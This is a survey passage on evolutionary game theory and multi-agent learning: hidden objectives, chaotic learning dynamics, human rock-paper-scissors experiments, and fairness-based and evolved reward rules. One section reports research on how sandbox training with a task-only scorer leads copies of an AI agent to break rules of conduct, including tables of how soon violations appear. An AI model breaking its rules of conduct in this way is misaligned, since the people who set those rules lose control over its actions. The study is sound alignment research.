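Players who learn from repeated meetings may not need to see each other's objectives. In the quantity game, suppose an unbiased seller meets the same rival every day and produces the best response to the rival's quantity from the day before. If the rival has a bias of 0.25, the unbiased seller's quantity approaches 0.25 and the rival's approaches 0.5, as they would if the bias were visible. An impostor would have to keep producing 0.5 to get the benefit, and would then be behaving like a biased seller. This argument requires long relationships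 and a bias that persists even though the biased seller finds every day that the price is lower than it expected. It also assumes a particular learning rule, and simulations in which learning rules compete can test others.

### Matching with similar players

Cooperation can also survive with hidden objectives if players with the same objective meet more often than chance would produce. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied this case in 2013. Write σ for the probability that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer with the same objective. If newcomers use strategy x and everyone else uses y, the newcomers' average payoff is

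(1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x)

Alger and Weibull showed that selection favours players whose own objective has this form:

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The first part is the player's material payoff against its actual opponent. The second is what it would earn if the opponent used the same strategy, so κ measures how much weight the player gives to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Alger and Weibull call such a player *Homo moralis* and proved that, under fairly general conditions, the stable degree of morality is κ = σ. A population with κ = σ already plays a best reply to itself under the same objective that determines whether newcomers succeed, so a newcomer who behaves differently earns less.

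In the prisoner's dilemma, let x and y be the two players' probabilities of cooperating. The material payoff is

π(x, y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy

and two players who both cooperate with probability x earn 1 + 3x − x² each. Maximising the partly moral objective against an opponent of the same kind gives

x = (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ)

when κ is between 1/4 and 2/3. Below that range the players always defect, and above it they always cooperate. If κ is one half, they cooperate two-thirds of the time and earn 2.56 on average.

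When siblings each inherit an objective from one randomly chosen parent, σ is one half, and players in the stable population cooperate two-thirds of the time. A rare defector in this population meets another defector half the time and earns 1, and it earns 3.67 in its other meetings, for an average of 2.33. A rare unconditional cooperator averages 2.5. Both earn less than the rest of the population. With random matching, σ is zero, so the stable objective is the player's own payoff, which agrees with the results for hidden objectives.

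This objective gives no weight to what the actual opponent earns, so it is not altruism. The formula takes σ as given, but people often choose whom to deal with, and their preferences affect the choice. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete unless it includes this effect. Preferences could then create the non-random matching that helps them survive, for example if cooperators prefer to deal with each other.

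### Copies that share the same risk

In all these examples, an objective matters because players interact. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) show that selection can favour choices that look like mistakes even when players have no effect on each other. They study a "lineage", a population of copies of an AI agent. Each copy chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct when the two conflict. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send or withhold a document that a user has requested.

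In the example, the environment rewards the task action in 80 per cent of generations and the conduct action in the rest. Within a generation, it rewards the same action for every copy. Each copy that takes the rewarded action produces m copies in the next generation, and the others produce none. Copies inherit a probability of choosing each action, which is a disposition rather than an objective.

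Let f be the share of copies that take the task action. The lineage is multiplied by mf in a generation that rewards the task and by m(1 − f) in one that rewards conduct. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

The slope of this expression is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.8. The lineage therefore grows fastest when 80 per cent of its copies take the task action. Each copy then earns the reward with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, although it could raise that probability to 80 per cent by always taking the task action.

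Suppose m is 2 and the environment rewards the task in eight generations out of ten. A lineage with f = 0.8 grows to 6.9 times its original size, and one with f = 0.9 grows to 4.4 times. A lineage that always takes the task action dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. Its *expected* size after ten generations is larger, at 110 times the original compared with 22 times for f = 0.8, but that average combines an 11 per cent chance of growing 1,024-fold with an 89 per cent chance of extinction. Gamblers who divide their money in proportion to the chances of winning follow the same principle, which John Kelly described in 1956.

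The best share is sensitive to the assumptions. Brennan and colleagues found that it rises from 80 to 88 per cent if the reward is common to all copies only half the time and otherwise varies independently between copies. If the reward always varies independently, the lineage should always take the task action, because some copies are certain to succeed in every generation. It should also do so if copies that break the rule keep at least 20 per cent of their offspring. The result assumes a lineage large enough that chance does not affect the shares.

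In each situation, the environment draws the rewarded action independently of what any copy does and with the same probabilities in every generation, so the copies do not play a game against each other. They cannot compete for the same reward, help each other or tamper with the process that evaluates them. If the reward for an action fell as more copies took it, its frequency would depend on f, and the calculation above would no longer apply.

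### How later training reverses learned conduct

A designer usually does not know how often the environment will reward each action. Brennan and colleagues therefore consider a lineage that learns by counting. With an even starting point, its probability of taking the task action after n experiences of a situation, k of which rewarded the task, is

(1 + k)/(2 + n)

Even without individual learning, a population's average probability follows the same formula if the population starts with lineages of every fixed probability in equal numbers and selection changes only how common each lineage is.

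Suppose that people never reward breaking a certain rule, and that the agent has met the situation 100 times. Its probability of breaking the rule is then 1/102. Developers now train it further in a test environment, or sandbox, where an automated scorer rewards only task completion. After n rounds in the sandbox, the probability is

(1 + n)/(102 + n)

It reaches one half after 100 rounds. In general, reversing the agent's usual behaviour takes as many sandbox rounds as there were earlier rounds of learning the rule. The first violation comes much sooner, because small probabilities add up over many rounds. Brennan and colleagues compared this learner with one that forgets, moving its probability a tenth of the way towards the latest result each time:

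| Memory | Earlier rounds rewarding conduct | Sandbox rounds until the agent breaks the rule at least half the time | Sandbox rounds until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets | unlimited | 7 | 5 |

The figures for a first violation assume that an evaluator checks one copy per round. For the learner that counts everything, the median time to a violation grows with the square root of the earlier experience, so a hundred times as much experience makes that time less than ten times as long. Checking many copies at once shortens the time further. The forgetful learner has the advantage only when the environment changes and old experience becomes misleading.

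A designer could instead forbid the task action in a given situation, so that the agent has nothing to learn there. The agent then never breaks the rule, whatever happens in the sandbox, and if people really never reward the task in that situation, this is also the best policy for growth. If they reward it 5 per cent of the time, the lineage dies out after 20 encounters with the situation on average. This outcome is so severe, again, because of the assumption that an unrewarded copy leaves no offspring.

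Fixed weights do not solve the problem either. Brennan and colleagues considered agents that score each action by a weighted sum of the task's value and the rule's value, with constant weights, and choose the action with the higher score more often. If the task has any weight, a valuable enough task makes such an agent almost certain to break the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

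In experiments with small neural networks, the outcome depended on what the networks learned to do and whether they kept training on old data. Networks that predicted which action the environment would reward, and trained on their whole history, came close to the human reward frequencies. Their violation rate for rules that people always upheld was 12 per cent after about 21 sandbox rounds per situation. For similar networks that trained only on the newest data, the rate was more than 97 per cent after an average of 3.5 rounds.

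By contrast, networks that used a standard reinforcement-learning method to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always taking the action that the environment rewarded more often. This is best for a single copy but, under the model's assumptions, eventually fatal to a lineage. Ordinary reward training may therefore fail to produce the mixture of actions that selection among lineages favours. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether language models trained on human judgements and then in a sandbox follow the same pattern.

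## Simulations and laboratory experiments on cycling

In matching pennies, learners who follow the replicator equation repeat the same cycle forever, so their behaviour is predictable. With a third action, it may not be. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, solved the two-population replicator equation numerically for rock-paper-scissors and found chaos. Two pairs of learners could start with almost identical strategies and soon behave quite differently, although nothing in the equation is random.

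### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

In Sato and colleagues' version of the game, a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie ε to the first player and −ε to the second. They give the example of two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, when viewers prefer sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme, the one with the better programme gains viewers from the other. The game is zero-sum for any value of ε, and in its only equilibrium both players choose each action a third of the time.

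Each player's three probabilities sum to one, so two numbers describe a strategy and a pair of learners moves through a four-dimensional space. When ε is zero, their path appears to stay on a doughnut-shaped surface as it winds around. When ε is not zero, some of these surfaces break up, and a path can wander through a region of the space. To see the difference, Sato and colleagues recorded where paths from 25 starting points crossed a fixed slice of the space. The crossings of a regular path lie along a curve, while those of a chaotic path are scattered over an area.

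They also reported Lyapunov exponents for five starting points. These exponents give the average rate at which a small difference between two paths grows or shrinks. With ε = 0, every exponent was close to zero, as expected for regular motion. With ε = 0.25, three of the five paths had a clearly positive exponent, the largest being 0.049, and with ε = 0.5 four did. At a rate of 0.049, a small difference doubles about every 14 units of time, while a small loop round the equilibrium takes about 11. The four exponents of each path should add up to zero, and two of them should be zero. The calculated values met both conditions to within about 0.001.

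Under this chaos, the players' average payoffs are the same as in equilibrium, but payoffs vary more from step to step. Sato and colleagues argue that the chaos also protects the learners, because an opponent who could extrapolate could exploit a strategy that followed a regular path. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will therefore either reach a Nash equilibrium or behave chaotically. But they did not simulate a player who tries to forecast, and chaos this weak gives only partial protection. An opponent who knew the equations, and the current strategies to within 0.1 per cent, could typically forecast the strategies to within 10 per cent for about 94 units of time, or almost nine laps.

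If the tie payoffs do not cancel, the game is no longer zero-sum. With tie payoffs of −0.1 for one player and 0.05 for the other, the players approached a cycle from rock to paper to scissors. The time they spent at each action grew by a steady amount, not by a constant factor as in Shapley's game. With 0.1 and −0.05, this time still grew on average, but irregularly. Sato and Crutchfield found that learners who gradually forget can have chaotic attractors, for example with tie payoffs of 0.5 and −0.365. When the second payoff was 0.025 instead, the learners settled into a regular cycle.

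These calculations show that learning can be unpredictable even in a very simple game without any noise. Chaos is harder to recognise in AI agents that learn from sampled actions. Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that multi-agent training runs often diverge even with identical settings, but random exploration alone can cause this.

### Randomly generated games

To find out whether such behaviour is unusual, Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games with 50 actions per player. They drew every payoff from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and kept the payoffs fixed while the players learned. A parameter, Γ, set the correlation between the two players' payoffs from the same outcome. It is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 if the payoffs are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

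The players used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that economists have fitted to human play. In each round, a player multiplies its score for every action by 1 − α and adds that action's expected payoff against the other player's current strategy. It then chooses an action by applying a softmax to β times each score. A large α means a short memory, and a large β means a strong response to differences in score. When α and β are both small, learning follows the selection-mutation equation for Q-learners, with α/β as the temperature.

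The players' long-run behaviour fell broadly into three regimes:

| | Short memory (large α/β) | Long memory (small α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs opposed (Γ below 0)** | One resting point | Cycles or chaos |
| **Payoffs aligned (Γ above 0)** | One resting point | Many resting points |

The boundary between convergence and chaos depends on Γ as well as on memory. In large two-player zero-sum games, any forgetting makes learning converge, which agrees with the proofs about regularised learning. As the payoffs become less strictly opposed, learners need shorter memories to converge. Galla and Farmer found the most complicated chaos at Γ ≈ −0.6 with very long memories, and could not explain why the peak was there.

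In one chaotic run, the probability of an action could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise again in a burst. This is possible only because the players also update their scores for actions they did not take. An agent that learns only from the actions it takes would never try the action again, so it could not discover that it had become profitable. The results therefore apply more directly to algorithms that can calculate what every option would have earned, such as a trading program with access to past prices, than to trial-and-error learners.

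Parameters fitted to human experiments give an α/β of about 0.03, which would mean that people's memories are long enough for chaos unless the game is close to zero-sum. Galla and Farmer warn that these experiments used games with only a few actions, and that the fitted values varied considerably between games. They also conjecture that no algorithm can learn some games, because predicting high-dimensional chaos would take too much data. Their simulations cannot establish this because they cover only one family of learning rules.

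### More players, and more realistic games

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to p players. For games with very many actions and unrelated payoffs, they calculated that learning settles at a unique resting point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718, and payoffs are scaled so that games of different sizes are comparable. The threshold is 1.65 for two players and 4.95 for ten, so ten players must forget three times as fast as two, relative to how strongly they respond to payoffs. With three or more players, chaos also occurs in zero-sum games at some positive rates of forgetting. As the number of players grows without limit, the unstable region covers every fixed value of α/β.

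Simulations could test this only in much smaller games. With ten players and ten actions each, a computer would have to store 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues gave each player 50 actions in two-player games but only four in five-player games. They ran each simulation for up to 500,000 steps, checking every 10,000 steps whether the strategies had stopped changing or begun to repeat. If neither had happened by the end, they classified the run as chaotic, although some of these runs might have settled later. In two-player games, the simulated boundary was close to the predicted one. In five-player games, the learners settled at somewhat lower rates of forgetting than the theory requires, which they attribute to the small number of actions.

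Random games may also be a poor guide to real ones. In a random game, the payoffs from different actions are unrelated, but a shop that charges 10.01 instead of 10.00 will earn almost the same. The two sellers in the earlier quantity game have a continuum of actions, yet they converge if each keeps choosing the best response to the other's last quantity, because their payoffs vary smoothly and each has a single best response.

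Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, generated random games under constraints meant to represent properties of real games. They found that cycles of best replies predicted when six well-known learning algorithms would fail to converge, and that these cycles dominated in games that were both complicated and competitive. Researchers can therefore look for such cycles in a particular game to judge whether learning is likely to converge, without assuming that the game resembles a random one.

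A large number of players doesn't always prevent convergence either, as Johnston and colleagues' result about simple best-response rules shows. That result concerns games with few actions per player, whereas Sanders and colleagues' formula assumes very many actions and players who adjust their probabilities smoothly. The effect of memory also varies. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017) found that in games with two players and two actions each, either longer or shorter memory may make cycles or chaos more likely. To predict what a group of AI agents will do, one would need to know their number, their learning rule and the structure of their game.

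### Predicting averages when play is chaotic

Chaos rules out long-range forecasts of the players' strategies, but their average behaviour may still be predictable. In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) studied exponential weights with finite steps in two-option congestion games, where large steps can produce chaos. They follow many starting points at once and calculate the fraction of time play spends in each part of the strategy space. If these long-run fractions are the same for any smooth spread of starting points within some region, they form a natural invariant measure. This measure gives the long-run average of any continuous function of the players' strategies, including their payoffs, total cost and regret.

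Even when the average strategy is at equilibrium, the average of a quantity such as congestion can differ from its equilibrium value. Bielawski and colleagues proved that if the average strategy converges to an equilibrium from almost every starting point, then the average of any linear quantity equals its equilibrium value, but the average of a convex quantity, such as many measures of congestion, can equal or exceed it. The earlier example of two roads illustrates this, though its drivers cycle regularly. When the share on the first road alternates between 86 and 14 per cent, it averages 50 per cent, as in equilibrium, but 86 per cent of drivers are on the crowded road at any time. Across both roads, drivers earn about 0.25 each on average, compared with 0.5 in equilibrium.

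Cycling therefore halves the drivers' payoffs, although it left average payoffs unchanged in Sato and colleagues' zero-sum game. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* draws the same contrast for chaotic play. Learners with fixed step sizes can have large regret in games where their interests are closely aligned, which leads to persistent miscoordination and inefficient use of common resources.

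Some of Bielawski and colleagues' games have more than one natural measure, so even the long-run averages depend on the starting point. In other games, the starting point determines whether play becomes chaotic or follows a regular cycle. Their congestion game also has only one variable, the share of users who choose the first option. A similar calculation could predict average congestion for AI systems that route traffic or allocate computing capacity, but only if someone knew the learning rule and its step size, and neither changed.

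### Populations of 200,000 learners

So far each role has had a single learner or a single average strategy. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) simulated 200,000 separate learners, paired at random at every step to play a game once. In some populations, learners used policy gradient, adjusting their strategies to earn more against their partner's current strategy. In others, they used learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which each learner predicts how its partner will learn from the encounter and accounts for its own influence on that learning. All populations began with strategies clustered around an even mixture.

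| Game | Policy-gradient population | LOLA population |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | Everyone comes to hunt hare | Everyone comes to hunt stag |
| **Hawk-Dove** | Splits into near-pure Hawks and Doves | Splits in the same way, but the average takes longer to settle |
| **Rock-paper-scissors** | Splits into three near-pure groups, with continuing cycles | Everyone comes to mix evenly |

In this stag hunt, hare always earns 1 and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Hare is the better choice against someone who hunts stag half the time, unless a shared stag is worth more than 2 to each hunter. A LOLA learner also takes into account that hunting stag teaches its partner to hunt stag. It will almost certainly not meet that partner at the next step, so it benefits mainly because other LOLA learners have been teaching its future partners. In mixed populations, enough LOLA learners could draw policy-gradient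 learners towards stag as well. The outcome also depended on the stag's value.

In Hawk-Dove, a LOLA learner that trained against itself chose Hawk 70 per cent of the time, which is not an equilibrium and leaves both players worse off than at equilibrium. In the large population, however, the average strategy came close to the mixed Nash equilibrium. Few individuals used that mixture, since most almost always played Hawk or almost always played Dove. After 10,000 steps, it was still unclear whether all of them would eventually adopt a pure strategy.

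The three groups in rock-paper-scissors form because a softmax learner changes very slowly once it almost always chooses the same action. A few learners at a time still move towards whichever action beats the largest group, until they become the largest group and others learn to beat them. A policy-gradient learner training against itself instead spirals slowly outwards from the equilibrium, while LOLA spirals inwards.

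Bouteiller and colleagues point out that the average strategies ended near Nash equilibria only because learners were matched randomly. If the pairs were fixed in Hawk-Dove, each would end up with one Hawk and one Dove, so half the population would play Hawk however harmful fights were. Many deployed agents repeatedly face the same few competitors. The simulated learners also updated using their partner's exact action probabilities, which an agent that sees only actions would have to estimate.

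### Experiments with people

People cycle in rock-paper-scissors under some conditions. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014) had groups of eight play continuously. Each person's payoff at every moment depended on what the whole group was doing, and a coloured "heat map" on the screen showed which choices were currently profitable. People could adjust their strategies only slowly in one treatment and instantly in another. In control treatments, everyone chose at the same time in separate rounds.

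To measure cycling, the experimenters plotted each group's mix of actions as a point in a triangle, drew a line in the triangle as a "tripwire", and counted how often the point crossed it in each direction. If the mix wandered at random, the point would cross about equally often in both directions. The groups that adjusted slowly showed distinct cycles whose size, speed and direction agreed with standard learning models. Cycles were more erratic when people could adjust instantly, and weak or absent in the control treatments.

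Nash equilibrium predicted average play fairly well, as it does for the replicator equation in zero-sum games. But the "time average of the Shapley polygon" (TASP) matched some patterns that the equilibrium did not. This prediction assumes that learning moves away from an unstable equilibrium towards a cycle, and averages play around that cycle. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) had already compared the two predictions by adding a fourth action, called Dumb, to two versions of rock-paper-scissors. Each version had a single mixed equilibrium, stable under learning in one and unstable in the other.

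The finding that cycles are weak or absent when people play in separate rounds is disputed. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, argued that the tripwire calculation contained two mathematical mistakes. After correcting them and placing the tripwire in many positions, they found significant cycles in all the control treatments too. In another experiment, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, also found persistent cycles among people who met random opponents in separate rounds. Cycles therefore do not seem to require continuous time, though it may make them easier to see.

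*An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* tested whether the payoff for a win affects how close play stays to the Nash equilibrium. Groups of 12 people played 100 rounds in one of three treatments, with a win worth 1.1, 2 or 4. If a tie is worth 1 and a loss nothing, the Nash equilibrium is an even mixture of the three moves in all three treatments. But the single-population replicator equation predicts that small departures from that mixture will grow if a win is worth less than 2 and shrink if it is worth more. Groups were far from the even mixture more often when a win was worth 1.1 than when it was worth 2 or 4.

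The payoff experiment is the stronger evidence for evolutionary models, because it changed the equilibrium's predicted stability without moving the equilibrium. Its results with people do not show how AI agents respond to wins and losses, so researchers would need to repeat it with such agents. The players in Cason and colleagues' experiment saw a display of profitable choices, which many deployed agents lack. That experiment's treatments suggest that the speed of adjustment is also worth varying, because software can often change its actions much faster than people can.

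## Simulations in which learners' objectives evolve

Models that use the indirect evolutionary approach usually assume that players reach an equilibrium before selection acts on their objectives. But learners may take a long time to get there, and in a game with several equilibria, their objectives can affect which one they reach. McAvoy and colleagues therefore simulated learning as well as selection.

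### Two learning rules

The main example is a donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 2. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it earns −1 and the other earns 2. The players use memory-one strategies, and a repeated game lasts about 1,000 rounds on average. At each learning step, one player generates a trial strategy by shifting its current probabilities of cooperating by random amounts of up to 0.1. It adopts the trial strategy only if that would score better than its current one against the other player's current strategy.

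Selfish learners score a strategy by their own payoff. The alternative rule, which McAvoy and colleagues call fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), scores it either by the sum of both players' payoffs or by how small the gap between them is. If the payoffs currently differ by d, the learner uses the sum with probability

exp(−d²/2σ²)

and otherwise uses the gap. The number σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates, and for this game it is 0.1. An FMTL learner then always uses the sum when payoffs are equal, but uses it only 32 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.15, and 1 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.3.

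### How one learner changes its partner

Suppose that both players start by always defecting. Two selfish learners stay there for ever, because cooperating with an unconditional defector costs 1 and brings nothing back. If one of them is an FMTL learner, the following happens instead:

1. Both payoffs are 0, so the FMTL learner tries to raise the sum. Any cooperation raises it, so the learner begins to cooperate occasionally. If it cooperates in 5 per cent of rounds, it earns −0.05 and its partner earns 0.10.
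2. The selfish partner still does best by defecting, and rejects any trial strategy that includes cooperation.
3. The payoffs now differ by 0.15, so about two-thirds of the time the FMTL learner tries to narrow the gap, which means cooperating less with a defector. This keeps its losses small.
4. The learner's response to cooperation can meanwhile drift, because it affects neither payoff while the partner never cooperates. Each trial strategy changes it along with everything else.
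5. Once the learner rewards cooperation enough, the selfish partner earns more by cooperating, and starts to do so.

Suppose that the FMTL learner cooperates with probability p after its partner has cooperated and q after its partner has defected. If the partner cooperates once, it loses 1 and gains 2(p − q) in the next round, so it benefits if p exceeds q by more than one half. As the partner cooperates more, the gap between the two payoffs closes, and the FMTL learner goes back to raising their sum by cooperating more itself. The pair almost always ends in full cooperation.

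McAvoy and colleagues also started 100,000 pairs of learners from random strategies. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6 per cent of runs, and nearly all the rest ended in mutual defection. When one learner used FMTL, more than 99 per cent of runs ended close to the highest total payoff.

The partner never needs to know the FMTL learner's objective, since it responds only to the effect on its own payoff. This differs from the models in which objectives affect the outcome because other players can see them. Two selfish players could also sustain the final payoffs in equilibrium. FMTL makes learners more likely to find a good equilibrium that was already available, whereas the biased sellers discussed earlier reach an outcome that would not be an equilibrium without their bias.

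The rule needs both of its parts, raising the sum of the payoffs and narrowing the gap between them. A learner that only tries to raise the sum usually ends up cooperating unconditionally while its selfish partner defects, so it earns −1 and the partner earns 2. A learner that only tries to narrow the gap gets equal payoffs, but often low ones, since mutual defection also gives both players the same payoff. Combining fairness with the learner's own payoff does little better than selfish learning.

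Whether learners can escape mutual defection also depends on the game. McAvoy and colleagues proved that a learner trying to raise the sum of payoffs can always leave mutual defection if one player's cooperation raises that sum. In the prisoner's dilemma used in earlier sections, it raises the sum from 2 to 5. But if mutual defection earned each player 3, mutual cooperation earned each 4, and a lone cooperator earned 0 while the defector earned 5, one player's cooperation would lower the sum from 6 to 5. Neither player could then raise the sum alone, and two FMTL learners could be stuck in an outcome that both rate poorly.

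### The effect of the learning horizon

To see which rule spreads, McAvoy and colleagues put both into a large population with random pairing. Each pair stays together for n learning steps, where n is called the learning horizon. The replicator equation then changes each rule's share of the population according to the average material payoff the rule is earning after n steps.

In the donation game, selfish learning wins if the horizon is shorter than about 20 steps, because by then an FMTL learner has begun to cooperate but a selfish partner has not yet responded. This happens even though everyone would earn more in a population of FMTL learners. Between about 20 and 60 steps, either rule can win, depending on their starting shares. Beyond about 60 steps, FMTL takes over from any starting share. When pairs learn until they settle, FMTL spreads quickly even if only one learner in a thousand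 uses it at first.

FMTL spreads even though a selfish learner always earns at least as much as its FMTL partner. While FMTL is rare, selfish learners mostly meet each other, and because 6 per cent of those pairs cooperate, they average about 0.06. An FMTL learner in the same population earns nearly 1. Its selfish partners do just as well, but there are too few of them to raise the average for selfish learning. Once FMTL is common, a selfish newcomer also ends up cooperating and earns nearly 1, so selection against selfish learning is weak, and drift could bring some of it back in a small population.

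The threshold of 60 steps also makes the process look faster than it would be in practice. If each step follows a repeated game of about 1,000 rounds, 60 steps take about 60,000 rounds. Selection in the model does not take into account what the learners earned while learning. If it counted total earnings, FMTL learners would have to make up their early losses, so the horizon would have to be longer.

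A shorter horizon may be enough if learners interact only with a few neighbours on a network, because FMTL learners then meet each other more often. McAvoy and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 in which individuals imitate each other instead of trying out their own variations. Average payoffs rose with the number of FMTL imitators, and a selfish imitator would always have gained by switching to FMTL.

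### Where selfish learning survives

McAvoy and colleagues repeated the exercise with other games. In the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Chicken, each player would rather defect if the other cooperates and cooperate if the other defects. In the hero game, players earn most by choosing different actions, which gives one of them 3 and the other 2. In some versions of these games, players earn the highest total by taking turns, with each cooperating every second round while the other defects. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended close to the highest total payoff and the rule that wins when the horizon is long.

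| Game | Two selfish learners | FMTL learner with selfish learner | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Donation game** | 6 | over 99 | FMTL |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best** | 5 | over 99 | FMTL |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worst** | 3 | 20 | FMTL |
| **Stag hunt (two versions)** | 38 and 63 | 60 and 90 | FMTL |
| **Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best** | 25 | 98 | FMTL |
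| **Snowdrift, taking turns is best** | over 99 | over 99 | Nearly neutral |
| **Hero game** | over 99 | over 99 | Nearly neutral |

FMTL spreads only in games where selfish learners lose much of the available payoff. In the last two games they lose almost none, so FMTL has no advantage, and selfish learning does better over shorter horizons because FMTL reaches its final outcome more slowly.

Fairness makes no difference to selection in these two games. Two selfish learners in the hero game usually settle on an arrangement in which one always earns 3 and the other 2. Only 32 per cent of such pairs end with equal payoffs, compared with over 99 per cent of pairs that include an FMTL learner. But both kinds of pair average 2.5 per player, and the replicator equation depends only on each rule's average payoff. A concern for fairness survives in the other games because it protects the learner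 from exploitation while the pair moves towards a higher total payoff.

### A comparison with human learning

To examine whether people learn selfishly, McAvoy and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which 60 students played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents they did not know were computer programs. The payoffs were the same as in earlier sections, at 10 cents a point, so a student earned 30 cents for mutual cooperation and 10 cents for mutual defection.

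The programs played fixed memory-one strategies. Against the most extortionate program, a student's earnings above 10 cents a round were about a third of the program's earnings above 10 cents. Against the most generous one, the student's shortfall from 30 cents a round was about a third of the program's shortfall. In both cases a student earned most by always cooperating. Switching from always defecting to always cooperating would raise the student's average from 10 to about 19 cents against the extortionate program, and from about 22 to 30 cents against the generous one. But the extortionate program would then average about 37 cents, nearly twice as much as the student.

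A selfish learner should therefore come to cooperate with both programs, and simulated selfish learners did. The students came to cooperate only with the generous program. In the first three rounds, they cooperated 31.3 per cent of the time against either program. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4 per cent of the time against the generous program and 33.3 per cent against the extortionate one. For milder versions of the two programs, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

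Simulated FMTL learners behaved like the students, cooperating fully only with the generous program. In another experiment, this difference in cooperation disappeared when people knew they were playing against a computer, which suggests that fairness caused it. However, the students may also have withheld cooperation to press a supposed human for better terms, a selfish motive that would likewise disappear once they knew the opponent was a program. The data are stronger evidence against a simple selfish learner than for FMTL.

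### Limits of the model

The model compares only two hand-picked learning rules. A third rule might do better than either, and the simulations do not show that FMTL could develop gradually from selfish learning. McAvoy and colleagues also tuned σ separately for each game, usually to maximize FMTL's payoff against a selfish learner, the same rival it then had to displace. They report qualitatively similar results with a single value of 0.25.

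An FMTL learner needs to know its own payoff and its partner's, and how both would change under a strategy it has not yet used. Knowing only whether a change would be an improvement is enough, but even this is hard to know for an agent that sees only its own rewards.

The results also depend on each learner keeping the same partner for a long time. In a larger group, a learner has less influence on any one member, and it can punish a defector only by withholding cooperation from everyone.

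### Evolving the rewards of neural networks

In larger groups, evolving objectives produced little or no cooperation unless researchers changed how selection worked. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained agents with deep reinforcement learning in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only if players leave enough uneaten.

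Each agent learned from the apples it collected plus an "intrinsic" reward, which a very small neural network calculated from how much each player had recently earned. The network's weights were the part of the objective that evolved. In a population of 50, agents that collected more apples replaced those that collected fewer, and random mutations altered the weights. The researchers chose the network's inputs, but evolution determined whether another agent's success raised or lowered an agent's intrinsic reward.

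When Wang's team drew new groups at random for every episode and based selection on individual returns, these evolved rewards made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. An agent whose reward makes it clean the river also benefits four other agents, who can collect apples while it works. The cleaner earns less than they do, so selection removes its objective. McAvoy and colleagues' learners avoid this problem because each has a single fixed partner and gains from the change in that partner's behaviour.

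Either of two changes to the process produced cooperation. The first was to match agents with others that had recently been similarly cooperative. This worked only when rewards also evolved, and it required a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which the researchers supplied. The second was to give all five players the same reward network and select reward networks by the group's total return, while still selecting the rest of each agent by its individual return. This produced a similar level of cooperation even with random matching.

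The shared network resembles the extreme case of Alger and Weibull's model, in which newcomers meet only their own kind. Because each reward network plays only with copies of itself, an objective that sacrifices one player's return for a larger group return no longer loses to selfish objectives in the same game. The objectives evolved under selection that the researchers had chosen to favour the group. Companies that each select their own agents for individual profit would not create the same conditions.

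The evolved rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the networks were more complex, perhaps because agents had to avoid taking too much as well as help others.

Learners can also choose their own partners instead of being matched by a central organiser. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell and Leung (2026) analysed policy-gradient learners that do this and whose objectives stay selfish throughout. They proved that simple selection rules can promote cooperation by changing which opponents a learner meets, and therefore what it earns from each action. This requires learners to differ in their behaviour, since otherwise the choice of partner makes no difference.

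### Social objectives set by designers

Some studies use evolutionary terms but don't simulate selection. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each agent a string of artificial genes and a reward equal to its own payoff plus h times the other player's, where h is the fraction of genes the two agents have in common. The agents were tabular Q-learners, not neural networks.

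Cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, so it changes this reward by hb − c and is worthwhile when h is greater than c/b. This condition is Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton used to explain why animals help their relatives. In a population of 64 agents, one for every combination of six two-valued genes, the agents learned to cooperate with opponents above the threshold and defect against those below it. With b = 2 and c = 1, an agent should cooperate with opponents that share at least four of its six genes.

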